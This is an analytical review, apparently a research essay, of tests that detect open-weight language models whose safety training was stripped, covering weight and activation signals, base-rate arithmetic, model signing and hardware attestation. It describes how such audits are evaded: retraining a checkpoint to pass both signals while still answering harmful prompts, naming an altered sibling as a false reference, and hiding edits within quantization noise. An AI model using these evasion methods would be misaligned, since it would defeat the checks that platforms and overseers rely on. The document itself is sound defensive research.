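Fine-tuning also leaves signs in the weights. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards. The singular values of each matrix of differences, ΔW, measure how much the weights changed along each singular direction. The paper reports that the directions with the largest values correspond to newly learned behaviour. Its tool, WeightWatch, monitors those directions while the model runs, to catch backdoors and questions on topics the model was trained to forget. WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the answers given after a trigger in eight of nine backdoor experiments, and 67% in the ninth. It raised false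 alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

Hurtado turned this idea into a single number for a checkpoint, the share of the weight difference that lies along its largest direction:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …),

where the σs are the singular values of ΔW, from largest to smallest. If they are 3, 1, 1 and 1, then E₁ is 9/12, or 0.75. If all four are equal, E₁ is 0.25. Abliteration acts on a direction associated with refusal, so it tends to leave a concentrated difference and a high E₁.

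As a third sign, Xu and Sheng found that refusal-vector similarity fell to about 0.5 in two models with broken safety training. Both models descend from Llama 3, but Xu and Sheng list Llama 3.1, not Llama 3, among the originals. If they used Llama 3.1 as the reference, the difference between the two versions may explain part of the fall.

Other changes can also lower the similarity this far. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had retrained on the outputs of its R1 model scored 0.57 against a quantized copy of the original Llama, which leaves little room for a threshold between this model and the two altered ones. The low score may be correct, because this kind of retraining may weaken refusal as a side effect. The Qwen model that complied with 41% of Sokhansanj's requests came from the same DeepSeek project.

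### Fourteen models and four kinds of change

Messenger tested AMS on 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Seven were ordinary instruction-following models, two were base models, two were abliterated, and three were fine-tuned versions that their makers called uncensored. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests and searched the start of each answer for refusal phrases. This is a crude measure of compliance, since a model that rambles without refusing may count as compliant.

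The results suggested four kinds of change that affected the activations differently. The table gives an example of each. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the original model.

| Effect on activations | Example | Separation | Similarity of direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little separation | Dolphin-2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Smaller separation, different direction | Abliterated Llama-3.1-8B | 5.67 → 3.33 | 0.55 | 57% → 93% |
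| Same separation, different direction | Abliterated Gemma-2-9b | 4.66 → 4.54 | 0.83 | 5% → 100% |
| Almost no effect | DarkIdol, from Llama-3.1-8B | 5.67 → 5.45 | preserved | 57% → 97% |

The makers of the two abliterated models used different procedures, both called abliteration. The procedure applied to Gemma barely changed the separation, even though the model went from refusing almost everything to refusing nothing.

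Messenger estimated how well AMS would do on new models by setting its thresholds on 13 of the 14 models, classifying the remaining one, and repeating this for each model in turn. Ten of the 14 classifications (71%) matched the expected category. Two of the four errors are debatable. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had low separation, which matched its behaviour but not its label, and AMS rated the abliterated Llama as having no safety training rather than weakened safety training. The other two were clear failures, because AMS passed both the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol.

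But most of the models were easy cases for a safety-removal test. The base models never had safety training, and Dolphin's makers trained base models on data with the refusals filtered out. Only three of the 14 models had safety training that was later removed. Without a reference model, AMS flagged one of the three.

Messenger reports that using a reference also catches the Gemma model, but the model would have passed the written rule at the layer AMS normally selects. At that layer, the direction had a similarity of 0.83, above the minimum of 0.8, and the separation had fallen by about 15%, less than the 20% allowed. The similarity dropped as low as 0.70 at other layers. A similarity of 0.83 is also well within the range that Xu and Sheng found for ordinary fine-tuning, although they averaged over many layers.

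Neither version of AMS detects DarkIdol. Messenger measured its separation at every layer from 20% to 90% of the network's depth, and it never fell below 4.0. Raising the pass mark above DarkIdol's score of 5.45 would catch it, but would also fail four of the six ordinary models that had passed. DarkIdol's makers have not documented their training, but Messenger suspects that it changed how the model chooses its words and left the middle layers largely unchanged.

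That is plausible, because a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Hurtado cites a study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. They also found that training a model to comply hardly affects its representation of harmfulness. So a wide separation between harmful and harmless prompts may show only that the model can tell them apart.

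Across the 14 models, wider separation tended to go with less compliance (correlation −0.546), but it accounted for only about 30% of the variation in compliance. The correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but a rank-based correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was −0.423 and not significant.

The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger repeatedly resampled the 16 prompt pairs to see how much the separation depended on the choice of prompts. The typical 95% interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide, about as large as the pass mark, and 26 of 42 intervals included the pass mark. Single measurements also tend to be too high, because AMS picks the direction that best separates the particular prompts it is given. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead. Under that rule, four of the six ordinary models that passed would fail.

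AMS was resilient to quantization in the one ordinary model Messenger tried, Llama-3.1-8B. Storing the model's weights with 4 bits lowered the separation from 5.67 to 5.42.

### Combining activations and weights

Hurtado's audit uses one measurement of activations and one of weights, both relative to a reference model. The activation measurement is

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference),

where the gap is the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the reference model's refusal direction, across the middle third of the layers. If the reference has a gap of 10 and the candidate a gap of 2, ρ is 0.2. It stays near 1 while the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes it.

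AMS measures separation along the candidate's own direction, whereas ρ always uses the reference's. Rotating the candidate's direction therefore lowers ρ even if the two groups stay equally far apart. The drop may be small, since a rotation like the Gemma model's would lower ρ only to about 0.83 if nothing else changed.

Hurtado also used 500 pairs of prompts instead of Messenger's 16 for each concept. The harmful and harmless prompts in each pair have similar topics and start with the same verb, so the gap should reflect refusal more than subject matter or wording.

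The weight measurement, E₁, compensates for two weaknesses of ρ. Some tools remove refusals along several directions, and a gap measured along one direction captures only part of that change. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer may also decide during that reasoning whether to refuse, after the point where Hurtado measures the activations. In both cases the weight difference stays concentrated, so E₁ remains high. But E₁ also responds to concentrated changes unrelated to refusal, which ρ can help rule out.

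The two measurements have different scales, so Hurtado converts each to a number of standard deviations from its average and adds them:

s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁).

The minus sign is there because a low ρ is suspicious. A checkpoint with ρ one standard deviation below average and E₁ 1.5 standard deviations above average would score 2.5.

Hurtado compiled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models retrained by DeepSeek. Because each checkpoint had to be downloaded in full and run, Hurtado tested only 71, using a single workstation. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, judged their answers to harmful requests. Hurtado dropped 14 that still refused, leaving 57 altered checkpoints. The comparison group was 37 harmless edits: 26 fine-tuned models, 9 merges and 2 instruction-following versions.

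Hurtado first measured how well each score separated the two groups, then set a threshold using all but one family and applied it to the family left out. The table also includes AMS, which Hurtado ran on nearly the same checkpoints.

| Test | AUROC | Altered checkpoints detected in new families | False alarms in new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals combined | 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| Activation gap, ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% |
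| Weight concentration, E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% |
| AMS with a reference | 0.66 | 42% | 20% |
| AMS without a reference | not reported | 35% | 6% |

The combined score had a higher AUROC than either signal alone, and both improvements were statistically significant. The threshold also worked on families that were not used to set it. But there were few checkpoints, so the rates are uncertain. The 95% intervals are 81% to 96% for detection and 3% to 22% for false alarms.

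AMS's poor result deserves some caution because the developer of a competing test reported it. But it fits Messenger's own results, in which two of the three models with deliberately removed safety training passed the version of AMS that doesn't use a reference.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Hurtado checked 59 of them with Granite Guardian, a guard model from another developer, and its labels matched on 55. In three of the four disagreements, the model answered without refusing, but Granite Guardian did not classify its answers as harmful. But dropping the 14 checkpoints that still refused probably made the task easier. They were a fifth of those Hurtado finished testing, and a platform would receive such partly successful edits too.

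When Hurtado set the threshold using all four families together, the audit caught 53 of the 57 altered checkpoints. The four it missed were ordinary abliterated models. It caught every checkpoint made with tools that spread the change over several directions, although these had seemed harder to catch.

### Harmless edits that look like tampering

At the same threshold, the audit flagged 5 of the 37 harmless edits: 3 of the 26 fine-tuned models and 2 of the 9 merges. The difference between those two rates could easily be chance, but there is a good reason to expect trouble with merges. Suppose someone makes a merged model by taking a share α of its weights from a model D and the rest from the reference model B. The difference between the reference and the merged model is

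B − [(1 − α)B + αD] = α(B − D).

Multiplying a matrix by α multiplies every singular value by α, which cancels out of E₁. A merge that takes only 10% of its weights from D therefore has the same E₁ as D. If D's difference from B is concentrated for a harmless reason, such as a small amount of training on a narrow task, mixing in even a little of D produces a high score. Merges of several models are more complicated, but E₁ still measures the shape of a change regardless of its size.

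Merging can also disturb the activations, which may be why Xu and Sheng's merged models had lower refusal similarities on average than quantized or fine-tuned ones. But an alarm about a merge is sometimes correct, since the most compliant model in the earlier version of Sokhansanj's study was a merge that included another uncensored model.

Edits that strengthen safety cause false alarms for a different reason. ΔW and −ΔW have the same singular values, so adding a change to the weights and subtracting it give the same E₁. Hurtado showed this with an abliterated model that refused only 12% of harmful requests. Further training made it refuse all of them, but E₁ was still 1.0, the highest possible value. Official safety training can also leave concentrated traces. Zhong and Raghunathan had an AI model describe the main directions of change in Meta's instruction-following version of Llama 3.1,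 and 5.5% of the descriptions mentioned refusal.

In principle, ρ should not flag a model with strengthened refusals, because the model's gap should not shrink. But none of the 37 harmless edits strengthened refusals, and Hurtado acknowledges that this makes the false-alarm rate optimistic.

Another of Hurtado's experiments points to the same weakness. An edit along a direction orthogonal to the refusal direction left ρ at 0.99 and raised E₁ to 1.0. Hurtado presents this as an edit that can be detected in the weights but not in the activations. But the edited model still refused every harmful request, so a platform looking for missing safety training would be wrong to flag it.

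The comparison group also had no quantized copies, although quantized models are very common among public uploads. Rounding errors usually spread over many directions, so they should lower E₁. A lower E₁ would make false alarms less likely, but could also cause the weight measurement to miss an altered checkpoint. Hurtado's results don't show how large either effect would be.

Even a large deviation does not show what kind of edit was made. *Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) compares the structure of altered checkpoints from two model families and several removal tools with the originals, and reports deviations from 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the level the test accepts. This is good evidence that the edits leave large traces, but a deviation far above the limit may mean only that the limit is very strict. Harmless fine-tunes and merges may exceed it too,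 so they would be the useful comparison. Hurtado describes the method as detecting deviation in any direction, so it identifies changed models, not missing refusals specifically. Coslett's company, Fall Risk AI, has patents pending on this line of work and stands to gain if platforms adopt such tests.

### How often a flag would be correct

In Hurtado's evaluation, 61% of the checkpoints were altered. The share would be much lower on a platform where anyone can upload a model, so at the same error rates, a flagged checkpoint there would be less likely to have been altered.

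Suppose 10,000 people each upload a checkpoint and 1% of the checkpoints, or 100, are altered. At the rates Hurtado measured on new families, the audit flags 90 of them. It also flags 11% of the other 9,900, which is 1,089 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,179 flags are correct:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.11) ≈ 7.6%.

If 20% of the uploads are altered, the same audit produces 1,800 correct flags and 880 false alarms, so 67% of its flags are correct. The table also includes an altered share of 0.4%, because Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were roughly that fraction of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

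| Share of uploads altered | Correct flags per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 36 | 1,096 | 3% |
| 1% | 90 | 1,089 | 7.6% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 880 | 67% |

If 1% of uploads are altered, the interval of 3% to 22% for the false-alarm rate means that 4% to 23% of flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flags to be correct. Showing that a test is that accurate would take more than 300 harmless checkpoints with no false alarms, and Hurtado had 37.

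A platform could raise the share of altered models among those it audits by checking only some uploads, such as those that claim to be faithful copies of a well-known model but don't match its hash. The audit would also be more useful as a first filter than as a reason to remove a model, and Hurtado recommends that a flag lead to a manual review. If 1% of uploads were altered, the platform would have to review about 12% of all uploads, and these would include 90% of the altered ones.

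The obvious way to review a flagged model is to ask it harmful questions, and a platform could do that for every upload instead of taking internal measurements. Messenger's 20 requests took two or three minutes per model. Hurtado's audit has to be compared with that option, especially since Hurtado used answers to harmful questions to decide which checkpoints counted as altered. On this evidence, the internal signals are good predictors of how a model would respond to a short set of harmful questions.

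Messenger argues that internal tests have two advantages over questioning a model: they are faster, and someone can train a model to refuse well-known test questions while it answers others. Internal tests do save time, but not much unless the questioning is thorough. A full run of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, takes 30 to 60 minutes. The second advantage would matter more, but none of these experiments tests it. Hurtado excluded altered checkpoints that refused the harmful questions, so all the remaining ones answered them.

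### Uploaders with nothing to hide

The main limit of all this evidence is how researchers found the models. Sokhansanj searched for words that uploaders use to advertise missing safeguards. Both of Xu and Sheng's altered models have "abliterated" or "Jailbroken" in their names, and Messenger's tests included three models with their safety training removed, all with similar labels. Hurtado's altered checkpoints are public, and their makers described them as abliterated or uncensored. These uploaders want people to find their models and know what they do, so they have no reason to disguise the change.

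Someone who wanted to pass off a stripped checkpoint as the original would avoid those words, so a keyword search would miss it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, calls finding such models at scale the biggest barrier to in-depth study. Researchers therefore don't know how many disguised checkpoints exist, or whether they resemble the advertised ones.

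A detection rate of 90% applies to models whose makers were not trying to avoid detection, and it could be much lower for models whose makers are. Hurtado shows that an uploader can defeat the audit by supplying a false reference model or by training a checkpoint against the measurements. The false-alarm rate is less affected, because most people who upload harmless models have no reason to disguise them.

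## Safety audits against an informed adversary, and the need for a trusted reference

Hurtado's audit measures ρ, the share of the reference model's refusal gap that a checkpoint keeps, and E₁, the concentration of the change to the checkpoint's weights. An adversary who knows this can retrain a checkpoint until both signals look normal or, without any training, supply a false reference.

### A checkpoint trained to pass

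In the retraining experiment, Hurtado acted as an owner with full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The retrained checkpoint had an E₁ of 0.29 and a ρ of 1.82. A stripped model usually has an E₁ near 1 and a ρ near 0, so both signals looked benign. But the judge model, Qwen3Guard, rated its answers unsafe on all 20 harmful prompts that Hurtado had kept out of training.

The checkpoint lost little ability. It scored 0.58 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 0.59 for the original, and 0.51 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 0.57. Hurtado notes that ordinary abliteration does about as much damage, so people who already use uncensored models would probably accept the loss.

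Hurtado fine-tuned Qwen models in six ordinary ways, and E₁ stayed high even when a model became uncensored. An uploader is therefore unlikely to pass the audit by accident.

One success proves that evasion is possible. The 20 unsafe answers leave little doubt that the checkpoint had lost its refusals, since the 95% interval for its rate of unsafe answers runs from 83% to 100%. But the experiment covers one model from one family, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed, how much compute they would take on a model a hundred times larger, or whether a large model would lose more of its ability. Hurtado ran everything on a single workstation, so the attack evidently took little hardware at this scale, at least for the person who designed the audit.

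The ρ of 1.82 is odd, because an intact model should have a value near 1. Messenger's comparison with a reference flags large increases in separation as well as decreases, and a similar rule for ρ would have caught this checkpoint. That rule might also flag models whose makers had legitimately strengthened their refusals. An owner who knew about the rule could aim for a value closer to 1, and Hurtado did not test how much harder that would be.

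### A false reference

Supplying a false reference is much easier. Let R be the weights of the clean model and A the change that removes its refusals, so that a stripped model has weights R − A. Suppose the candidate is another stripped version, R − A′. Compared with the clean model, the difference is

R − (R − A′) = A′,

which is the concentrated change that E₁ detects. If the uploader names the other stripped model as the reference, the difference is

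(R − A) − (R − A′) = A′ − A.

If the two changes are similar, most of the difference cancels. The activation signal fails for the same reason. A candidate with a refusal gap of 2 has a ρ of 0.2 against a clean model with a gap of 10, but 0.8 against a stripped model with a gap of 2.5.

| Reference used | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True parent | E₁ = 1.0 | Detected |
| Clean pretrained version of the parent | E₁ = 0.77 | Detected |
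| Another altered version (two checkpoints) | ρ = 0.69 and 0.73 | Missed both times |
| The candidate itself | No weight difference, ρ = 1 | Missed |

The second row represents an honest mistake. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base model instead of its true parent, the instruction-following version. The difference in weights then included all of the instruction training, which made it less concentrated, but the abliteration was still the largest part. Subtracting a clean relative's weights can't cancel the abliteration, because the relative doesn't contain it.

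This is only one example, and Hurtado reports only the weight signal for it. The same mistake might affect the activation signal more, because base models usually separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly, which would make the gap in ρ's denominator unusually small.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether a verifier can tell what a chip is doing from its electricity supply, using a reference recording that the chip's operator might corrupt. It calls the failure "loud" when a bad reference causes constant alarms about legitimate work, so the verifier knows something is wrong, and "silent" when the verifier misses hidden training and sees no alarm. In Hurtado's audit, naming an altered sibling as the parent is a silent failure. Naming a parent of a different size would be a loud one, because the examiner could not subtract the weights.

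### Signing the original

Model signing lets an examiner obtain the reference without relying on the uploader. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the publisher lists all of a model's files with their hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can then check the files against the list and verify the signature with the publisher's public certificate. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the signing standard, has worked with Google to add model signing to the model-sharing site Kaggle.

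This stops the reference attack as long as the examiner insists on the original developer's signature. An uploader can't produce Alibaba's signature for a stripped Qwen model, but they can sign it with their own key. That signature will be valid, so the examiner has to check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, separates three claims that a signature can support:

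- integrity, that the files have not changed since someone signed them
- provenance, that someone made the model by a stated process from stated inputs
- a property, such as a score on a particular test.

In each case the signature identifies who made the claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. CoSAI adds that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing it at both points.

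Few developers seem to report tools of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open language model families and found no mention of methods for tracing a model's provenance. That may understate what developers do, because one of the ten families is NVIDIA's.

### Files that someone has legitimately changed

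A signature shows whether a file is the developer's original, but many people run a version someone else has converted. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies this problem for GGUF files. The developer signs the full-precision weights, and a volunteer then quantizes them and publishes the smaller file. If the volunteer signs that file too, users learn who made it but not whether it is a faithful conversion.

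The most reliable check is to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, and none recorded everything needed to do this. All of them left out details of the software build that did the conversion. Missing details can sometimes be worked out, though. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and the published information was enough for only one. After they worked out two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly. One of these details was a compiler setting that changes how the computer rounds numbers. If everyone used the same setting, different computers would usually produce the same file, with almost no loss of quality.

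Without an exact match, the examiner has to tolerate small differences, and an adversary can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could make small random changes to about 0.2% of a model's weights without exceeding the differences that honest conversions produce. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted change that altered the model's answer to a chosen question.

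Even an exact match shows only that the conversion was faithful. If the source model had already lost its safety training, a faithful conversion would reproduce the loss. Liu and Tsai also cite attacks in which a model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after honest quantization. Neither repeating the conversion nor having secure hardware certify it would reveal this, so a safety audit should test the version that people will run.

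Fine-tuning is harder to verify than quantization. The examiner would need the training data and a record of the whole training run, which few uploaders provide. Cryptographic proofs of training could in theory replace that record, but Casper and colleagues report that current proofs are far too expensive for large models and mostly cover simple facts, such as whether the training included certain data. For most fine-tuned models, the examiner therefore still has to judge from measurements and behaviour whether the safety training survived.

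### Letting the examiner choose the reference

A platform often has to find a model's parent itself. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million model pages on Hugging Face listed a base model. The platform can use a lineage test to search for the parent without relying on what the uploader says.

Lineage tests suit this job because most of them give nearly the same result after a model loses its safety training, and someone passing off a stripped model wants it to match its parent. If they disguised its origin, the platform would find no match and could treat the model as unaudited.

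The main danger is that the list of candidates could include models uploaded by the public. The closest match might then be another stripped version with the same change, which is the reference an adversary would want the lineage test to select. The platform should therefore search only originals that their developers have signed. This also keeps the search manageable. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing every relationship on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, whereas checking each upload against signed originals would take only a few dozen. This approach works less well for merged models, which have several parents.

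If there is no signed original, the examiner can audit the reference too. Hurtado suggests this as an extra safeguard but has not tested it. But Hurtado's audit needs a reference of its own, so checking one reference would require another. Messenger's scanner can work without a reference, but when run that way it missed most of the altered checkpoints in Hurtado's tests. A better check would be to ask the supposed original some harmful questions, since an ordinary stripped model would answer most of them. A determined adversary could still prepare a decoy that refused the questions.

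### Hiding the probes and adding signals

A trusted reference still leaves the problem of an owner who retrains the checkpoint. Private probes worked well in the TrFP experiment, where the attacker practised on a different kind of prompt from the owner's. But in Hurtado's experiment, the checkpoint passed even though the final measurement of ρ used prompts and refusal directions that had played no part in the attack. Those prompts were of the same general kind as the attack prompts, so an unfamiliar kind might have worked better. Hurtado also cites McGuinness and colleagues, who trained models to evade activation monitors they had not encountered. Hiding the prompts does not protect E₁, because E₁ doesn't use any.

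Adding signals should make evasion harder, but only if they respond to different things. Hurtado's two signals compensated for each other's weaknesses on public models, yet one attack defeated both. As noted earlier, two numbers place few limits on a model with more than a billion weights, which helps explain this result.

Hurtado suggests measuring how the model represents harmfulness as well as refusal. That might catch some altered models. But Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to comply barely changes how it represents harmfulness, so a clean model and a stripped one could look much the same on that measurement too.

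### Asking questions the model has not seen

Hurtado's retrained checkpoint passed both internal measurements, and only its behaviour showed signs of the retraining. It answered every harmful prompt, so an examiner who tried even a few would have been suspicious.

Messenger warns that a model could be trained just to pass the test. New prompts make this harder because the model has to refuse requests that its maker couldn't predict. For example, a model that complied with 15% of such requests would refuse 20 independently chosen ones in a row only about 4% of the time. But many ordinary models also answer some harmful requests, so a single unsafe answer doesn't prove tampering. The examiner should give the trusted reference the same prompts and compare how often each model complies.

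An owner who wanted to pass both kinds of test could hide the unsafe answers behind a secret trigger, as in a cryptographic backdoor. This would suit an attack on someone else's product, but not a public uncensored model.

### When the weights are genuine but the service is unsafe

Many people use models through a company's website or programming interface and never see the weights. The company usually adds its own instructions, called a system prompt, and sometimes filters that block certain requests or answers. These instructions and filters can determine how the service behaves even if the underlying model is exactly what the company says it is.

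In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI apologized and blamed an update to code that ran before the model, according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction had accidentally been included in the system prompt. If xAI's account is right, a hash or fingerprint of the weights would have been the same before, during and after the incident.

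Added layers can also make a service refuse more often. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared how often hosted models refused biology research questions, and found unusually high rates for Anthropic's. Almost all of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same policy code, so the study attributes the pattern more to how users reached the models than to the weights. A service's refusals can't show that its weights have kept their safety training, because a filter might be producing those refusals. Anyone who later obtained the weights could run them without the filter.

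A customer who can only ask questions may be unable to tell which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models from full-precision ones by their text did no better than chance. Comparing exact answers didn't work either, because honest services running the same model gave different answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own system prompts, software and randomness settings, often without documenting them. An examiner who compares a service with a single reference setup could mistake any of these choices for a substitution.

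Hardware attestation can provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs software in isolation and produces a signed statement of what it ran. Cai and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The protection reduced throughput by about 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once and by 15% when it handled one. Attestation requires suitable hardware, published hashes for the weights and software, and a provider willing to take part.

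The statement also covers only what the provider runs inside the protected environment. If the system prompt and filters sit outside it, the provider can change them without affecting the statement. Customers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer and anyone else who vouches for the components. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes a system for checking such statements, but acknowledges that the system can't detect false endorsements from a compromised trusted party and that other attestation systems have the same weakness. Even a reliable statement would identify the model without showing that it was safe.

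### Whether a beatable audit is still useful

Hurtado describes the audit as effective triage but warns that it is not tamper-proof. Evading it still took effort in Hurtado's experiments, where ordinary fine-tuning did not defeat the audit and the successful attack required knowledge of the method and further training. Likewise, Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard built into an open model, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes sufficiently difficult. An audit that forces adversaries to do extra work could be worthwhile for the same reason.

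An audit could also catch altered models that developers deploy by accident or that uploaders mislabel. Nobody has disguised these models, but a keyword search wouldn't find them. No study has measured how common they are.

The opposing argument is that a published test mainly catches people who aren't hiding. Makers of uncensored models usually advertise them, so a platform can find most of those by reading their names. Makers who conceal the change most need catching, and they have the strongest reason to learn how the audit works. Evading an audit could also quickly become easier. Mossad automated the disguising of copied code, and somebody could do the same for model audits. A platform that trusted the result might then be worse off than one that had no audit and remained cautious.

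The false-reference attack strongly supports this objection because it requires no training. But a platform can prevent the attack by choosing signed references itself, which forces the adversary to retrain the model. The argument about effort is then much more convincing. Its strength still depends on what retraining costs for larger models and how many uploaders would bother, and Hurtado's results from a single small model can't settle either question.

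The platform can manually review a model that the audit flags, but a pass is weak evidence of safety when the uploader has a reason to cheat. Displaying each pass as a safety badge would also give adversaries a reason to train for the audit, which they wouldn't have if the platform used the results only to choose which models to review.
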